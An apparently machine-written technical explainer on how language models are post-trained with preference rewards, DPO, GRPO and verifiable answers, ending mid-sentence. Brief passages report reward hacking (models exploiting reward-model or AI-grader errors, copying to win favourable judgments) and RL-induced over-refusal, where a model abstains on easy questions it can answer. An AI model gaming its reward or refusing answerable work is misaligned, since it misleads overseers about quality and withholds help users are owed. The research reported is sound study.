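Researchers trained text generators on whole-response rewards well before ChatGPT. Machine translation had BLEU, an automatic score that counts the short runs of words a translation shares with a human reference, and summarization had ROUGE, a similar family of scores. In 2015 Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook trained recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, directly on these scores with REINFORCE, and the scores rose.

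Higher scores did not always mean better text for readers. In 2016, Google applied the same kind of refinement to its translation system and gained nearly one BLEU point on English-to-French translation, but human raters saw no improvement. A year later, Romain Paulus and colleagues at Salesforce trained a summarizer on ROUGE alone, and it had the highest ROUGE scores but the least readable summaries of the models they compared. RL raised the score in both cases, but word overlap was a poor measure of quality.

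In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI instead asked people to choose between texts, learned a reward from their choices, and used it to train models to continue stories and summarize articles. Even then, favorable judgments could reward unintended strategies such as copying, as AI Engineer notes in a timeline of post-training.

OpenAI applied the method to all kinds of instructions in InstructGPT. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who helped with InstructGPT's RL, described the steps in a 2022 interview on the podcast TalkRL. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations, then collected comparisons between pairs of responses, partly on prompts that users had typed into its website. A reward model learned to predict which response people would prefer, and RL trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. Schulman estimated that this improved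 the model about as much as making it 100 times larger would have. After some RL, a model begins to exploit the reward model's errors, so the method allows for collecting new comparisons and training again.

### Preference training step by step

Take two summaries of the deposit post, A and B. A rater reads both and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that each text has a score $r$ and that the chance of a rater preferring A depends only on the difference between the scores:

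$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

EPFL's *ee 628 Lecture 05 Alignment* (2025) gives an equivalent form, in which the difference in rewards is the logarithm of the odds. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 1.1, the odds are about 3 to 1, and A should win 75% of the time. Adding 10 to both scores does not change the odds, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

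Developers usually build the reward model from the language model, replacing the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. Training minimizes a loss equal to the negative log of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.29 if the rater picked A and 1.39 if the rater picked B.

Schulman recalled that raters for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web, might spend half an hour on a comparison that yielded only one bit of information. They also rated coherence and factual accuracy separately, but the extra ratings barely improved training. Raters also had consistent biases, such as preferring longer answers. The formula itself can't represent every pattern of preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that raters with different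 views can collectively prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

RL then trains the policy to earn a high reward without moving far from its starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model after SFT:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

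The average of the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the trained model is penalized for drifting from the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$, a summary that is 20 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model gets a penalty of about 0.3, which lowers a reward of 1.5 to 1.2. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* calls this penalty the main practical lever against over-optimizing the reward model.

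Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Its starting point is that the objective above has a known best solution, in which each response's reference probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

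The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, this leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

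At the start of training both ratios are 1, the implied preference is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. To reach 75% with $\beta=0.1$, the ratio for the preferred summary must become $e^{11}$, or about 60,000, times the ratio for the rejected one. For two 50-token summaries, this could mean making each token of the preferred summary about 12% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 10% less likely.

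*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk by one of DPO's inventors, credits DPO with reducing the cost and complexity of the older pipeline and making strong open chat models such as Zephyr and Tülu possible. DPO in this basic form isn't RL, because the model trains on a fixed set of response pairs and doesn't generate its own responses during training. But it learns from bad responses as well as good ones, so it still answers Goldberg's complaint about positive-only feedback.

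### Answers the model doesn't know

In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, Schulman gave a different reason for wanting RL. He described a pretrained model as holding something like a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it to turn those facts into answers. If the SFT data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars* and the genre is already in the graph, the model learns to answer from its stored facts. But if they include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and that name is not in the graph, the demonstration "Solo" teaches the model to answer confidently without having the fact.

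Goldberg explained the argument for knowledge-seeking questions, as opposed to creative requests or questions whose answer is in a supplied text. When the model doesn't know the answer, SFT can make it memorize that one pair, which helps little with other questions, or teach it to make things up. The people writing the demonstrations can't avoid such questions because they don't know what the model knows. With RL, invented answers are usually wrong and score badly over time, so Goldberg concluded that RL is necessary for this kind of question. Distillation should cause two problems: a student model copying ChatGPT would learn to make up answers when ChatGPT knew the facts and it didn't, and to decline questions that it could answer but ChatGPT couldn't.

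The RL half of this depends on how the reward treats "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $\lambda$, and abstaining earns 0. A model that is right with probability $q$ expects $q-\lambda(1-q)$ from answering, which is positive only if

$$q>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", a model has reason to guess however unsure it is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that ordinary post-training scores answers this way. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) tested the point by using RL on trivia questions. When a correct answer scored 2 and both errors and abstentions scored −3, the models increasingly guessed. When abstaining scored 0 instead, answering was worthwhile only above 60% confidence, and the models increasingly abstained. Both runs used RL, so the difference came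 from the score for abstaining.

A reward based on human preferences doesn't automatically make a model truthful. Schulman acknowledged that a ranking shows which answer people prefer but not how much more correct it is, and that raters tend to approve of what sounds right. One reader replied to Goldberg that in InstructGPT's own results, the SFT models hallucinated less than the RL-trained ones. Another answered that this was true only of the largest model, and by a small margin. Either way, InstructGPT is poor evidence that RL from preferences makes models more truthful.

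The claim about SFT has been tested more closely. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a 1.5B model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before fell about 15 points from its peak, while training on known facts alone did no such damage. Invented places with realistic names caused a lot of forgetting, but places with random codes for names caused almost none, even with a million new facts. Schulman's mechanism doesn't explain this difference, because a model that was simply learning to answer regardless of what it knew should be damaged equally by any unfamiliar fact. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly overwrite similar old ones. They cut the loss to about 2 points, still using SFT, by penalizing drift in the model's output probabilities. Schulman's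 claim could still be true, because it was about questions the model could never answer, and their test counts only errors on questions it used to get right.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) come closer to it and undermine the premise that nobody can find out what a model knows. They broke each demonstration into separate claims, had another model write five questions about each factual claim, and sampled two answers per question from the base model. They removed the claims that the base model couldn't recall consistently, and if too little remained, they replaced the demonstration with a refusal. They then ran ordinary SFT on a 4B model and asked it for biographies of 500 people.

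| | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the original demonstrations | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| SFT on the rewritten demonstrations | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| Alibaba's fully post-trained version | 243 | 6,100 | 60.5% |

SFT can therefore teach a model to decline, and almost all of the refusals were about people for whom the ordinary SFT model made things up. However, the model also lost half of the correct information. Alibaba's version refused about as often and gave more than twice as many supported claims, but it had far more post-training of every kind, so the table can't show how much of that was due to RL. The rewriting also has to be redone for every base model. *KARL* (2026) reports the same problem with SFT for abstention in general, and adds that models trained this way tend to memorize patterns of refusal and then refuse harmless questions.

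RL can cause far more severe over-refusal. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B model on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering easy questions fell from 1.000 to below 0.01, although the model still got 94% to 97% of them right when forced to answer. Training on the hard questions had reduced the model's general tendency to answer, which also affected the easy ones. Once the model rarely answers, the reward gradient almost vanishes, and the pull of the KL penalty shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

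GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. If only one of sixteen attempts gives an answer and the rest abstain, that attempt gets an advantage of 3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, regardless of the size of the penalty. A designer who sets the penalty to $\lambda=4.5$ to require 82% confidence therefore in effect requires 50%.

Che and colleagues designed their mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, which training data would not meet if answering usually got more reward than abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. Some SFT on abstention beforehand could help, as Goldberg had suggested, since RL can't reinforce "I don't know" in a model that never writes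 it. Che and colleagues prefer to train the model to always answer and report its confidence, rewarding accuracy in both. After training, software withholds the low-confidence answers. A 7B model trained this way answered 98% of the test questions with 94% accuracy.

Goldberg was right that training a model to copy unfamiliar answers is harmful, but "must use RL" was too strong. A developer who can probe what the model knows can use SFT instead, and one who uses RL still has to choose the right reward for abstaining.

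### Why a reward model helps at all

Swamy and colleagues note that studies have repeatedly found better results from training a reward model on human preferences and then using it for reinforcement learning than from DPO, which trains the policy on those preferences directly. This is puzzling because both methods start with the same human judgments. By the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, passing those judgments through a reward model can lose information about what people prefer but can't add any. Sampling more text from the policy doesn't add human judgments either, so DPO should do at least as well.

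They prove that under ideal conditions the two routes end at the same policy. In the simplest version of the argument, an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, replaces the KL penalty. The best policy for a reward $r$ then gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. Suppose that the reward model can express exactly the functions that a policy can, namely sums of token log-probabilities. The reward that best fits the comparisons is then $\log\hat\pi(y)$ for some policy $\hat\pi$, and

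$$e^{r(y)}=e^{\log\hat\pi(y)}=\hat\pi(y)$$

These probabilities already sum to one, so RL returns $\hat\pi$, the policy that direct fitting would have found. By the same reasoning, RL with a reference model is equivalent to DPO under some further assumptions.

The experiment contradicted the theorem. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarize Reddit posts. Ordinary DPO trained directly on human comparisons. For online DPO, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model, and sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy. They then used the summaries with the highest and lowest reward as the new training pair. The loss and all the settings stayed the same, so only the data differed. Online DPO beat ordinary DPO by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge. It also improved a model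 already trained with ordinary DPO, without any new human judgments. A second pass of ordinary DPO did not match that improvement.

They then considered several explanations for the gap and found problems with each. Feedback on the model's own samples might be more useful in itself, but this feedback came from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, and nobody has explained what the samples would add. Better control of drift from the reference model couldn't account for the gap, since both methods had the same penalty. The extra samples, though redundant, might have made the optimization easier, but nearly tripling the number of training examples by adding prompts barely changed the win rate. Reward models might also benefit more from varied data, yet online DPO still helped when every comparison came from a single model's samples.

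Reward models were better judges than policies. On held-out comparisons, a reward model that read the complete summary predicted preferences more accurately than one built from token probabilities. It was also better at picking the best of many new samples. The difference still needs explaining, because both kinds started from the same model and learned from the same data.

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that verifying a response is easier than generating one. Checking a route through a maze means seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Similarly, a judge can score a finished summary, but a policy has to give the first word a probability that reflects how good the summaries beginning with that word are likely to be. If neural networks learn simple functions from less data, the comparisons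 may be enough to learn the judge but not the policy. RL then needs to search only among policies that are best for some simple judge, whereas DPO searches among all policies. In support of this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage where judging is no simpler than writing. When Swamy and colleagues shortened the task to two-word summaries, which leave little to plan, online DPO beat ordinary DPO by only about one percentage point. They also replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a particular human summary. An exact judge would need to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could write it out. Online DPO gained nothing in this case, although there was room for improvement, since another pass of ordinary DPO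 helped slightly.

Both results fit the theory, but neither is conclusive. Two-word summaries have less room to differ in quality. A score that depends on a hidden reference is hard to learn, so a poor reward model could also explain the ROUGE result. The theory also predicts that the gap should close once there are enough comparisons to determine the policy directly, but the gap stayed roughly constant across smaller and larger shares of the available data. Swamy and colleagues take this to mean that summarization needs far more data than they had, which is plausible but leaves the prediction untested. Their theory is still the best account of the evidence so far. It implies that RL with a learned judge is worth using when good responses are easier to recognize than to write and comparisons are too scarce to teach the writing directly.

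### Rubrics and AI judges

Preference training remains part of standard practice. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) covers it alongside RL on checked answers, and DeepSeek-R1's final round of RL used both, with reward models for helpfulness and safety. However, the judge is now often another language model. Swamy and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between the two-word summaries because no human preferences existed for them. Goldberg anticipated a version of this in 2023, suggesting that a model good at comparing texts could check whether a response means the same as a human reference, so the policy could use its own wording.

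A single overall verdict leaves a lot to the judge's taste. For Sparrow, which Schulman mentioned in 2022 as a promising alternative, DeepMind had people look at one aspect of a response at a time and trained separate reward models for separate rules. Written rubrics extend this idea to individual prompts. A person or a strong model lists what a good response should contain, with a weight for each item, and an AI judge marks the items. For the tenant's question about suing, a rubric might give 5 points for explaining small-claims court, 3 for advising a written demand first, and 2 for asking which state the tenant lives in. It might subtract 4 for stating a legal deadline without knowing the state. A response that does the first two things but also states such a deadline scores 4 out of 10, and the trainer can use 0.4 as the reward.

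In 2025 *Rubrics as Rewards*, by researchers at Scale AI, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions, and its best version beat training with a judge that just rated each response on a scale. Later that year DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3.2 model on general tasks using an AI judge with a separate rubric for each prompt.

Unlike a ranking, a rubric can penalize a false statement and give credit for an honest "I can't tell", as the argument about abstaining requires. But a rubric can omit things its writer didn't think of, and tone is hard to capture in a list. The judge may also misapply the rubric. Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can grade, because an AI judge may give credit to hedged text. Misapplication is less of a problem when the items are more definite. Checking whether a response "gives the filing fee as $75" takes hardly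 more judgment than matching the final number in a maths problem.

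## The view that reasoning needs answers to be checked

A few lines of code can check that a response to the divisibility question ends in 400. Only someone who can solve the problem can write good working for it, and for hard problems such people are scarce and expensive. Textbooks and competition archives hold many questions with known answers, but far less of the reasoning a model would need to copy. SFT on the bare answers would train the model to write "400" straight after the question, with no working. Supporters of RL argue that the model can write its own working, and that checking the final answer against the key is enough to decide which working to encourage.

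### A sum over chains of thought

The working a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought. A dataset of questions and answers doesn't contain it, so it can be treated as a hidden variable. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the chance of a correct answer as a sum over every chain the model might produce:

$$p_\theta(x)=\sum_{z} m_\theta(z\mid x)\,\mathbb{1}\{f(z)=a^*\}$$

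Here $m_\theta(z\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes chain $z$, $f(z)$ is the chain's final answer, and $a^*$ is the correct answer. The last factor is 1 if $f(z) = a^*$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that in 15% of its attempts, the model counts the numbers by subtraction and correctly adds back the multiples of 10. In another 10%, it notices that only numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 qualify, or four in every ten. Both chains reach the correct answer, 400. The other 75% of attempts are wrong, mostly because the model forgets to add back the 99 multiples of 10 and answers 301. The success rate is the sum 0.15 + 0.10, or 25%.

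With a reward of 1 or 0, this success rate is also the expected reward, so RL maximizes it directly. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)=\sum_{z:\,f(z)=a^*} m_\theta(z\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log m_\theta(z\mid x)$$

RL therefore raises the probability of every correct chain, in proportion to how often the model already writes it. Nobody has to supply a chain or decide which of the two methods is better. But a chain with two errors that cancel also counts as correct, and a chain the model never writes contributes nothing.

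The idea is older than today's reasoning models. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) derived the gradient of the logarithm of this sum. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) connects RL to expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between inferring hidden variables and refitting the model to them.

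### One update of GRPO

There are too many possible chains of reasoning to sum over, so trainers estimate the gradient from a few attempts. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how well a partial response will turn out. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without this network and compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same question.

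Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the divisibility question and two of them reach 400. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

This gives $(1-0.25)/0.433\approx+1.73$ for each correct attempt and $(0-0.25)/0.433\approx-0.58$ for each wrong one. Every token gets the advantage of the attempt it belongs to, and the update works as in REINFORCE. If the trainer makes several updates from one batch, GRPO also limits how far it pushes each token's probability. With a typical limit of 0.2, it stops pushing up the probability of a token in a correct attempt once that token is 20% more likely than when the model sampled it.

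GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so, as *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) points out, it pushes down the correct steps in a wrong attempt as hard as the mistake. An attempt that correctly finds 499 even numbers and 199 multiples of 5, then forgets to subtract the 99 numbers counted twice, gets an advantage of −0.58 on every token. Comparing attempts within a group helps. If all eight attempts open with the same sentence about even numbers, the two correct ones push it up by 3.46 in total and the six wrong ones push it down by the same amount, so the net push falls where correct and wrong attempts differ. Real attempts rarely share exact wording, so the cancellation relies on averaging over many groups.

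The usual formula also divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so each token in a long wrong answer is penalized less than each token in a short one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, corrected the formula and found that this stopped wrong answers from growing longer.

### Why the starting success rate matters

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose attempts all score alike. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ on each of eight attempts, the chance of this is

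$$P(\text{no signal})=p^8+(1-p)^8$$

With eight attempts per question, the share of groups wasted because every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails is about 92% at a success rate of 1%, 43% at 10% or 90%, and under 1% at 50%. Larger groups help but need more compute. At a 1% success rate, making 64 attempts per question takes eight times as much compute as making eight, and 53% of groups still have no success.

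An average success rate can hide this problem. In *Is it RL or Data?*, the untrained model got 42.5% of sampled attempts right on a test set with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard counting problems. If every problem had that success rate, about 1% of groups would give no signal. In training on a similar mixture, 26–29% of groups gave no signal over the first 25 steps, because the model almost always solved some problems and almost never solved others. Over the last 25 steps, the share was 61–70%.

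Developers can raise the success rate before RL with SFT on worked examples. Raising it from 1% to 10% increases the share of useful groups from 8% to 57%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* used a short supervised phase for this purpose before training a tiny model to solve mazes. The effect also appears at full scale in *DeepSeek-R1*, where the base model scored 15.6% on AIME 2024 and a version fine-tuned on thousands of examples of readable reasoning scored 59.0%. RL on reasoning tasks then raised that version's score to 74.0%.

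Pretraining can also help prepare a model for RL. DeepSeek's base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek credits this data with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Larger models also tend to start with higher success rates. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to answer weather questions using tools, 31.7% of a 4B model's attempts qualified as successes before any fine-tuning, compared with 55.0% for a 27B model.

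*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that conventional SFT before RL may limit the reasoning that RL develops. DeepSeek tried RL without any SFT because it had the same worry.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Before 2025, open work on mathematical reasoning mostly built synthetic solutions and fine-tuned models on them. That changed with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for which DeepSeek trained its base model with GRPO. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer between set markers, and rewarded it for correct answers and for following this format. A rule compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known ones, and the trainer ran test cases for programming problems. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale RL.

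Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The final AIME score of 77.9% was above the average human competitor's, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. (The first version of the report gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) records.) Responses grew much longer during training, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased at one point. Accuracy and response length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

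R1-Zero scored 75.8% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5% for the finished R1, which had gone through two rounds of SFT and more RL. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It also followed instructions poorly, scoring 46.6% on a test where R1 scored 83.3%. Training on checked answers had taught the model mathematics but had not made it pleasant to use, and R1's extra stages were largely meant to fix that.

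The result became less mysterious when Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's base model already produced "aha moments", in which it stops and reconsiders, before any RL. *SimpleRL-Zoo* obtained large gains from the same kind of training on several other base models, so the method doesn't depend on DeepSeek's model. These findings don't settle whether such training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

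The gains depend on checking the answers. *Is it RL or Data?* ran the same GRPO recipe with three different rewards on a model that initially scored 67.3% on the test problems. Rewarding correct answers raised the score to 78.7%. Rewarding any response that stated a final answer lowered it to 63.7%, and random rewards lowered it to 47.7%, though the last two results come from one run each.

### The method in 2026

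GRPO is still the usual point of comparison in 2026, and several new methods change how much weight it gives to hard questions. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues that the natural goal is to maximize the logarithm of the success rate, as in SFT, and that developers maximize the success rate only because it is easier to estimate from samples. Taking the logarithm divides each question's gradient by its success rate $p$. The table shows the weight each objective puts on an improvement in a question's success rate.

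| Success rate on the question | Plain expected reward | GRPO | Logarithm of the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which already gives extra weight to hard questions, but gives just as much to very easy ones. The new method, MaxRL, divides by the mean reward instead. With one success in eight attempts, GRPO's advantages are +2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure, while MaxRL's are +7 and −1. A group with no successes still gives no training signal, so MaxRL only approximates the logarithm, and the approximation improves with more attempts per question.

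MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks when used to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. It was also 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO when a perfect verifier could pick out the correct answer from many samples. The method assumes pass-or-fail rewards, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* leaves multi-turn tasks to future work.

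Other 2026 methods have moved in the same direction. *ANCORA* (2026) uses the same advantage in a system where a model learns partly by posing its own problems. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) aims to minimize the expected number of attempts needed for the first success. This number is $1/p$, which is 100 for a question with a 1% success rate and 2 for one with a 50% success rate, so the hardest questions dominate the average.

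### Sampling, filtering and copying

A simpler way to use a verifier is to sample attempts, keep the correct ones, and run SFT on them. This is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and it needs no advantages or penalties for wrong answers. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves that the gradient of $\log p$ is the average log-probability gradient over only the correct chains. SFT on a model's own correct attempts therefore follows that gradient exactly, if the attempts come from the current model and each question has equal weight.

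In practice, one or both conditions often fail. *Is it RL or Data?* sampled 192 attempts at each of 100 problems from the untrained model and fine-tuned it on all the correct ones (filtered SFT). A third of the problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct attempts. GRPO, with the same problems and the same number of attempts, scored 9.2 points higher than filtered SFT on the test. On the hard test problems, the untrained model scored 29.0%, the filtered-SFT models between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO models between 40.7% and 58.0%.

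Filtered SFT did better when it refreshed its data. On a selected set of 73 problems, GRPO led by 10.9 points. Three rounds of sampling and fine-tuning, each starting from the latest model, closed 3.2 points of that gap, or about 30%. The exact share is uncertain because re-evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. GRPO refreshed its attempts 300 times, and the experiment doesn't show how well filtered SFT would have done with as many refreshes.

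Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, refreshed the data throughout training. In every iteration, they sampled four attempts at each of 1,024 problems from a pool of about 860,000. The table shows the average score on three mathematics benchmarks. RAFT is the repeated filtering loop, and RAFT++ adds the correction and limits that GRPO uses when making several updates from one batch.

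| Training method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

With fresh attempts and plenty of problems, RAFT++ scores within a point of GRPO, while plain RAFT trails GRPO by 4.0 points on Qwen and 2.5 on Llama. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but together they suggest that much of RL's advantage over one round of filtered SFT comes from continually collecting new attempts. A developer with a good supply of problems can start with the loop and expect most of the benefit.

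Developers also combine the two. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical-world agents, describes RL as an expensive way to scale up reasoning. The model's developers first used RL to elicit reasoning, then had the resulting model attempt each question in a much larger collection four times. They fine-tuned a clean pretrained model on the correct attempts and ran a second stage of RL on it.

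### What wrong attempts add

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations and then fell behind. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety. A model trained only on its successes quickly settles on a few ways of solving problems, and then finds fewer new ones to learn from. Training the model to make wrong attempts less likely slows this loss.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight attempts at each. One version learned only from correct attempts and another only from wrong ones. The researchers then measured pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

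| Training signal | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with correct attempts at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model that was never rewarded for correct answers still improved by 12.5 points on MATH with a single attempt, and it lost nothing at 256 attempts. The model trained only on successes fell by 5.7 points at 256 attempts. The MATH results are more reliable than the AIME results, because AIME has only 30 problems and the pass@256 differences there amount to a few problems each.

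A model can learn from mistakes alone. Zhu and colleagues show that when training makes one token less likely, the probability goes mainly to the alternatives that were already likely. Suppose that after subtracting the evens and the multiples of 5, the model has a 60% chance of stopping at 301, a 30% chance of adding back the 99, and a 10% chance of doing something else. A penalty for stopping raises the score of adding back the 99, the correct step, three times as much as that of the other options. Training on a success instead lowers the probability of everything the model didn't write, including other correct methods.

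This works only if the model's next guess is reasonably good, and Zhu and colleagues recommend their weighted version for models with strong prior knowledge, such as Qwen. On Llama, however, Xiong and colleagues found that REINFORCE with scores of +1 and −1 did much worse than GRPO (24.2 against 28.4). The biggest improvement came from dropping questions that the model got wrong on every attempt. On those questions, a raw penalty makes every answer the model tried less likely, whereas GRPO automatically gives them all zero advantage. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) changed the rewards from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1, and its models failed to learn. GRPO would give the same advantages on either scale because it subtracts the mean, so this result is a warning about raw scores.

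Which wrong answers a model trains on also matters. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), adding training on wrong answers often produced worse models than RL alone. On Llama-3.1-8B, two such methods scored 23.42 and 22.46, against 24.53 for RL alone. Only wrong answers with plausible, well-formed reasoning helped on all three models tested, because obvious mistakes are too easy to tell from correct reasoning.

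Models can learn from mistakes through SFT too. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, built examples that contain a teacher's wrong attempt, then a prompt to reflect, then a correct solution. Fine-tuning on these worked better than fine-tuning on correct solutions alone, particularly on hard problems. RL, however, gets mistakes from the model's own current behavior, so nobody has to construct examples.

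### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI turned this kind of training into a service for outside developers, and its *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* offers a practical test of whether a task is suitable. The task must be clear and have verifiable answers. Experts working independently should agree on what is right, and software or a grading model must be able to score each response without a person. The model must already succeed sometimes, since RL can't improve a model whose scores are all at the minimum or all at the maximum.

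OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* adds that a task should be hard to guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing gets two of eight attempts right on average. GRPO would then give the two lucky attempts the same +1.73 as the two sound solutions in the example above. Asking for an open-ended answer makes lucky guesses much less likely.

OpenAI also prefers graded scores over pass-or-fail ones. Partial credit can separate eight attempts that would otherwise all score zero, which makes harder questions usable. OpenAI suggests starting with between several dozen and a few hundred examples, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands in DeepSeek's distillation data.

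OpenAI is closing the service. According to its *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and remaining customers can't start new jobs after January 6, 2027. The only model that the reinforcement service supported, o4-mini, was scheduled to shut down on October 23, 2026. But the advice also applies to other ways of running RL. AWS's *RFT*, the guide to Amazon's version, recommends RL with verifiable rewards for tasks that have a correct answer and a scoring function the developer can write.

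### Reference answers without a checker

Many questions have a good reference answer, but code can't reliably check responses against it. An explanation of why a company meets a security standard can be correct in many wordings, and a proof has no final number to compare. The simplest solution, which Goldberg suggested, is to have another model compare the response with the reference. In OpenAI's worked example, a model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half of the reward comes from an exact match on the verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), and half from GPT-4o's grade of the explanation against a reference. A correct verdict with an explanation graded 0.75 gets a reward of 0.875. The model being trained may learn to exploit the grader, a risk that is much smaller when the reward is an exact match with an answer such as "400".

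The sum over chains suggests a way to avoid a grader altogether. In place of the 1 or 0 for each chain, the trainer can use the probability that the model would write the reference answer after that chain:

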